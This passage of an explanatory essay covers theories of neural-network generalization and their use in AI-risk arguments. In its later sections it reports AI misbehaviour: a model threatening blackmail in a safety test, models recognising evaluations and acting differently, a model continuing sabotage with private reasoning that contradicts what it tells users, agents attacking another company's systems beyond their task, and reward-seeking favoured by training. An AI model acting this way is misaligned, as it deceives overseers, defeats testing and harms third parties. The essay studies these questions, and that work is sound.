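For language models, their case rests largely on how pretraining works. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), most pretraining assumes a single pass over a large body of text. Models also train on far more tokens than they have parameters. The open model Olmo 3 had about 170 pretraining tokens for each of its 32 billion parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaDA, a 2025 model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter.

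In linear regression, test error peaks at one parameter per data point, and these models have less than a hundredth of a parameter per token. The comparison is rough because tokens are not independent. Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so whether they count as overparameterized depends on whether an example is a token or a document.

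The single pass is a stronger argument because it does not depend on how anyone counts. At each step the model predicts text it has not seen before, apart from duplicates, and only then does training adjust its parameters. Memorizing a passage does not help if the passage never appears again, so the error during training is close to the error on new text. This largely answers the concern that a trillion-parameter model should overfit, provided developers have enough text. It does not explain why a model that predicts the next token well can also solve mathematics problems.

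### Delayed generalization in pretraining

Two studies report something like grokking in pretraining, but both had to redefine the term. The original definition compares accuracy on training and test examples of one task, and pretraining has no such split.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten snapshots of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, from a nearly single-pass training run. They counted a training passage as memorized once the model's error on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each snapshot to follow instructions and then tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering. They defined grokking as a rise in test scores long after the error on related training text had levelled off. They found such delays for particular groups of data, and the delays were longer for harder groups, but they found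 no single jump across the whole model.

Li and colleagues' definition of memorization is a problem because, as they acknowledge, the error on a passage may level off before the model trains on it. A model that predicts unseen text well has already generalized in the ordinary sense, and the later improvement is in a different skill.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the instruction training makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining. They trained much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For each pair, they picked out the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the words needed to judge it. If the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, they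 counted the pair as a training example, and otherwise as a test example. They define grokking as accuracy reaching 80% later on the test pairs than on the training pairs.

This happened for five of the six kinds of grammatical contrast that met their criteria, and random splits of the same sizes rarely produced a delay as long. But the random splits do not rule out the simpler explanation that phrases found in the training text are easier because they consist of more common words. The delays also fell within the first 2,000 training steps, whereas the delay in the original experiment was roughly 100,000 steps or more. Neither study found an effect as stark, and Jeffares and van der Schaar's claim still stands for grokking in the original sense.

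### What happens when text is repeated

Models may overfit if developers don't have enough new text to train them in a single pass. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of human writing, so researchers have begun to study what happens when a model is trained on the same text many times.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (November 2026), Yang, Miao and Bordelon reported training ordinary transformer language models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Error on new text followed the textbook U-shaped curve, reaching its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rising, while error on the training text kept falling. Larger models reached the turning point in fewer passes.

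*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) confirms that adding passes or parameters eventually causes overfitting when the text is fixed. But with well-tuned regularization, the error on new text fell steadily as models grew. The best weight decay was 30 times the usual strength. Averaging the predictions of several models also helps. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, four models together did better than a single model twice as wide that used the same amount of computation.

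The type of model matters too. Ni and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 21,000 training runs of models that fill in masked words. The formula implies that such a model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before getting worse, although this extrapolates far beyond the runs.

Language models have thus avoided overfitting largely because of how developers train them, and they are not immune to it. That supports the view that the textbook account of overfitting was never badly wrong about them. It also means this theory, which seemed to have little practical use when developers trained models on their data only once, is becoming useful again.

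### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, who argued in April 2026 that a theory is coming, are more ambitious than Wilson and more hopeful than Heaven's interviewees. They propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory of how networks change during training. Like the physics of gases, it would predict averages over a huge number of parts rather than follow each one. They concede that no unified framework exists and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were a decade or two ago. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, likewise describes understanding as "disproportionately nascent" and the research as fragmented. Simon and colleagues offer a set of partial successes as evidence that a theory is coming.

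Scaling laws are the best known. For a model with $N$ parameters trained in one pass over $D$ tokens, the error on new text closely follows

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the part of the error that no model can remove, because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word. The other two terms come from having too small a model and too little text. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, doubling the parameters would cut the second term by about 19%. Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs and use them to plan large ones.

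Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are similar, so the formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. A developer with four times the computation should double both, keeping the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

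Scaling laws predict a model's error but don't explain it. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's laws, which described the orbits of the planets before anyone could derive those laws. Their answer to why the error follows a power law and what sets the exponents is "We still do not know". Possible explanations include patterns in the data, such as the many rare facts and skills that a model picks up one after another, and details of the network and the training method. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models.

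Their other main success concerns the learning rate, the step size $\eta$ in the training rule. Too small a value wastes computation and too large a value makes training unstable. Developers used to find a good value by trial and error, which is very expensive for a large model, and the best value for a small model was usually wrong for a large one.

The theory asks how to adjust the settings as a network becomes wider, meaning that each layer has more units. Suppose the output is a sum over $n$ units:

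- If the network multiplies the sum by $1/\sqrt{n}$, and training shifts every unit by $\epsilon$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by $n\epsilon/\sqrt{n}=\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$. In a very wide network, tiny shifts are enough. The units barely change, and the network behaves like a regression on fixed random features.
- If the network multiplies the sum by $1/n$, the output changes by only $\epsilon$. The units have to change substantially, so the network learns features of its own.

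Extending the second choice to every layer gives the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Under μP the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Experiments with transformers confirmed this. But the derivation assumes infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths used in practice. It also concerns only efficient training and does not explain why the trained network generalizes.

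One sceptical reviewer of the paper objected that the field has mostly explained facts that were already known and has had little practical use. The reviewer accepted μP as an exception, but said that a toy model or plain experiments could have led to the same recipe. A few days later, after reading more of the older research, the reviewer partly retracted this. μP had come from years of cumulative work on very wide networks, including predictions that experiments later confirmed, whereas the reviewer had credited it to a single brilliant outsider. The reviewer still thinks a theory of why large networks generalize, and which features they learn, is far from established.

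## How the claim is used in arguments about AI risk

Heaven's article presents the missing theory as a safety problem as well as a scientific one. Lauro Langosco, a coauthor of the paper that tried to unify grokking and double descent, told MIT Technology Review that nobody would know what GPT-5, then a future model, could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it. Langosco thought this might be a medium-sized problem in 2024 but would become a very big one as models grew more powerful.

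Barak, then a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, wanted guarantees about models' behaviour. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had set up the team to work out how to stop a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue. Barak compared a powerful model that nobody can really control to a car that does 300 miles per hour with a shaky steering wheel.

Most of the article is about why large models don't overfit, and a theory explaining that would not directly meet either need. A generalization bound limits a model's average error on text like its training text. Two models could satisfy the same bound even if only one of them can write working malware, and a model with a low average error could still behave terribly in rare cases.

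### Later versions of the claim

Most later writers on risk who say that nobody understands these models are talking about what happens inside a trained model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an influential example, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in April 2025. He writes that nobody knows at a precise level why a model summarizing a financial document chooses one word over another. He traces many of the risks of AI to this opacity, and his argument does not involve overfitting. He argues that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour from a model's mechanisms, so they struggle to rule it out. They also have to discover "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, by trial and error.

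Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability research has come between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way it needs to go, but they give no calculation.

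They also record the opposite exaggeration. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and whose work on grokking is discussed above, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. When pressed, a partner at the firm later admitted that it wasn't true.

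Press coverage has stayed close to Heaven's wording but applied it to a different subject. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column said that AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work. Its main example was a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude, given access to fictional emails, threatened to blackmail an engineer for reasons Anthropic could not fully explain. In September 2026, another *Behind the Curtain* column went further, saying that the companies can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it.

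Some people promote the claim for its political effect. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" as a public message. The post speculates, while admitting it has no hard data, that most people imagine a programmer behind each of ChatGPT's abilities and would support regulation more if they knew otherwise. It also grants that researchers understand the training procedure and the network's design. One commenter objected that a model may be about as unpredictable as the weather, but that "no idea" is an exaggeration.

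### From ignorance to danger

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out the reasoning for the research group AI Impacts. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) In paraphrase:

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly modifying random ones towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that result.
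3. Systems with mechanisms that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic.

The historical premise is the weakest. Grace and colleagues themselves note that drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little knowledge of mechanisms. Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but a footnote to the same essay lists economies and human brain development among many systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. The argument can hold without this premise, because a danger can be serious even if it is not new.

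The description of how developers make AI systems is accurate, apart from the few mechanisms that researchers have since identified. The claim about undesired consequences is also plausible, but it is only a comparison, so it could be true even if both systems are very safe. Grace and colleagues similarly say that the argument gives reason to think the risks are unusually high but doesn't show how large they are.

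An argument from "nobody understands it" to "it is seriously dangerous" needs another premise. That premise might be that nobody can foresee what the next models will be able to do, that nobody can check what a model is disposed to do, or that testing cannot make up for the missing explanation. These are empirical claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### Forecasting abilities

Belkin told Heaven that without a fundamental theory it is very hard to have any idea what to expect from the models. People still make forecasts by extending trends, and over short periods they have sometimes done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The survey's starting point was 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's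 o3 model. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasts for the following year were worse. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, and they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other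 important open problems.

Todd blames many of the misses on two errors. One was expecting a rate of progress halfway between the fast pace since 2024 and the slower pace before it. The other was misreading benchmark scores, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. After correcting both errors, Todd made better forecasts without any new theory of neural networks. Todd had also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by this point.

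Mathematics is harder to explain away. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly expecting that models might solve hard problems with known answers well before they had new insights. No curve settled that question in advance, and scaling laws don't settle it either, because they predict a model's average error. Jesse Hoogland, a learning theory researcher, says in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) that performance on any particular benchmark is much harder to predict than overall improvement.

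Langosco's concern therefore holds in a weaker form than "nobody can know". Forecasters can often predict roughly how fast models will improve at tasks they can already partly do. They are much worse at predicting when a new kind of ability will appear, and recently they have mostly erred by underestimating the speed of progress, which leaves people less time to prepare.

### Looking inside

If researchers could read a model's aims directly, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour. Amodei thinks behaviour is especially poor evidence of deceit, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also argues that opacity makes the danger hard to prove. Nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, so the case for the danger rests on theoretical arguments. Some people find these arguments compelling and others find them laughable, and Amodei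 sympathizes with both reactions.

Networks are hard to understand mainly because they store more concepts than they have neurons, their computing units, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that a technique called a sparse autoencoder can pick out combinations of neurons that correspond to recognizable concepts, which they call features. They found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

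Changing a feature can change a model's behaviour, which is better evidence of what the feature does than a correlation. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace circuits, which are groups of features that act in sequence. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

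Anthropic's circuits also help explain part of Barak's French example. Amodei reports that they show how a model shares concepts across languages. If a French problem and its English translation activate the same features, a method the model learned in English can work on both. That would explain how a finished model transfers the skill, but not why next-token prediction produced shared features instead of a separate set for each language. Anthropic had also traced only a small number of the millions of circuits Amodei expects to exist, and had done so by hand.

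Yudkowsky and Soares describe another success, by the research lab Transluce. Many models of the time answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers found that several of the parts of a small Llama model most active during the question were ones they had linked to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that fixing such a bug in a five-line program would have been trivial.

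Applying these methods to a model's aims is harder. In one Anthropic exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but they knew there was a flaw to find. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place and still alter its knowledge by editing another. It also reports that when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function. Finding and disabling a component linked to deceit might therefore not remove the deceit.

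In 2025 Amodei announced that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2026, according to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing, wrote that checking models for misaligned behaviour was getting really hard and would need new techniques, such as ones from interpretability. The claim that nobody can verify a model's aims is therefore largely true so far.

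### Testing

Engineers rely on tests for many things they cannot fully explain, but tests of language models are harder to rely on because the models increasingly recognize them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a model that can both deceive and recognize a test may appear harmless during the test and act differently in use. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning text that models write before answering, but Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding those signs.

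Recognizing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic also tried to measure how often it does, using tools that read a model's internal state. By its count, the belief that it was in a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the good results.

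Better tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks that produced records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Two of the models could still tell tests from real use when prompted to, and all the models tested were older than Mythos 5.2.

Tests can reveal problems even if a good result is uninformative. In other tests, AISI gave models a task history that already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its statements to users, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models. AISI does not know why. The test found the problem without a theory to explain it, but a developer who does not know the cause will find it harder to fix, or to predict whether the next model will have the same problem.

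Failures have also occurred outside controlled tests. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Investigators could read its reasons afterwards, which counts against the idea that such behaviour is completely impossible to understand. But there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable too.

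### Theories of what training favours

The puzzle of generalization bears on risk in one respect. Many parameter settings fit the same data, so two models can behave identically in training but differently afterwards. Hoogland gives the example of a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, which would look the same during training as one that really shares them. A theory of which solutions training tends to produce might therefore help with safety as well as with overfitting.

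Singular learning theory, the subject of Hoogland's talk, gives each region of possible parameter settings a score of roughly

$$F = nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the error of the best setting in the region. The number $\lambda$ is low if many nearby settings are almost as good, which corresponds to a simpler solution. The theory predicts that learning favours the region with the lowest $F$.

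Suppose a complex solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution has an accuracy advantage of 10 and a complexity penalty of about 69, so the simple solution is preferred. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is about 92, so the complex solution is preferred. The preference switches abruptly at about 9,100 examples, even though the two errors are almost equal. Hoogland acknowledges that the theory describes an idealized form of learning, so researchers have to check whether its predictions hold for networks trained with ordinary methods.

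Other researchers study reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They want to know which traits spread as a side effect. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for the rest, and let $w$ be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. The change in the trait's frequency is then

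$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z).$$

If 20% of answers show the trait and training multiplies their probability by 1.5 on average, the share showing it rises to 30%, whether or not anyone meant to reward the trait. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that correlated with quality spread and one with a negative correlation declined. Both changes closely followed the equation. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

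Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a related framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If 1,000 training steps cover ten kinds of task equally, a strategy that helps with only one kind gets about 100 steps of reinforcement, while one that helps with all of them gets 1,000. A strategy that works across many tasks can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

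This is closer to what Barak asked for than a theory of double descent would be, because it connects the variety of tasks, which developers choose, to a behaviour they want to avoid. It still gives no guarantee about any particular model. Van der Weij and colleagues present it as a way to measure pressures that researchers have mostly argued about qualitatively.

### Drugs, crops and steam engines

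A common objection is that people safely use many things they don't fully understand. One commenter on the LessWrong post compared trained models to most pharmaceutical drugs and plant varieties, and thought it would be somewhat misleading to tell the public that nobody knows how any of these work.

Those who reply accept grouping AI models with drugs and crops but deny that they are all equally safe. A drug does not endanger people who don't take it, and a new crop will not resist control in ways no plant has before. People have also bred plants for thousands of years, long enough to rule out many dangers. These are good reasons to trust drugs and crops, but they apply much less to a new AI model that can act on other people's computers.

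Another commenter pointed out that engineers control rocket exhaust through the rocket's design, even though nobody can steer it after ignition. Developers likewise control a model through its training data. Models that are good at chess have seen a lot of chess. The commenter thought safety researchers should pay more attention to how models generalize from data. Hoogland similarly describes alignment as largely a matter of choosing the right data. This is a fair correction to the idea that developers have no control, but it applies more to a model's usual behavior than to what it might do in rare or unfamiliar situations.

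Hoogland argues for more science by pointing to steam engines, which also came before the theory that explained them. Engineers had improved the engines by tinkering. In 1817 a boiler on a steam packet exploded at Norwich, killing ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also asked for research into how engines would behave at higher pressures, and thermodynamics followed within decades.

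The committee's practical measures did not have to wait for thermodynamics, so the story also supports the view that engineering can make AI safer before theory catches up. Hoogland accepts that guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities are the modern equivalents, but doubts that tests will be enough as models grow more powerful. A boiler cannot recognize a pressure test, so how it behaves during one is good evidence of how it will behave at the same pressure in use.
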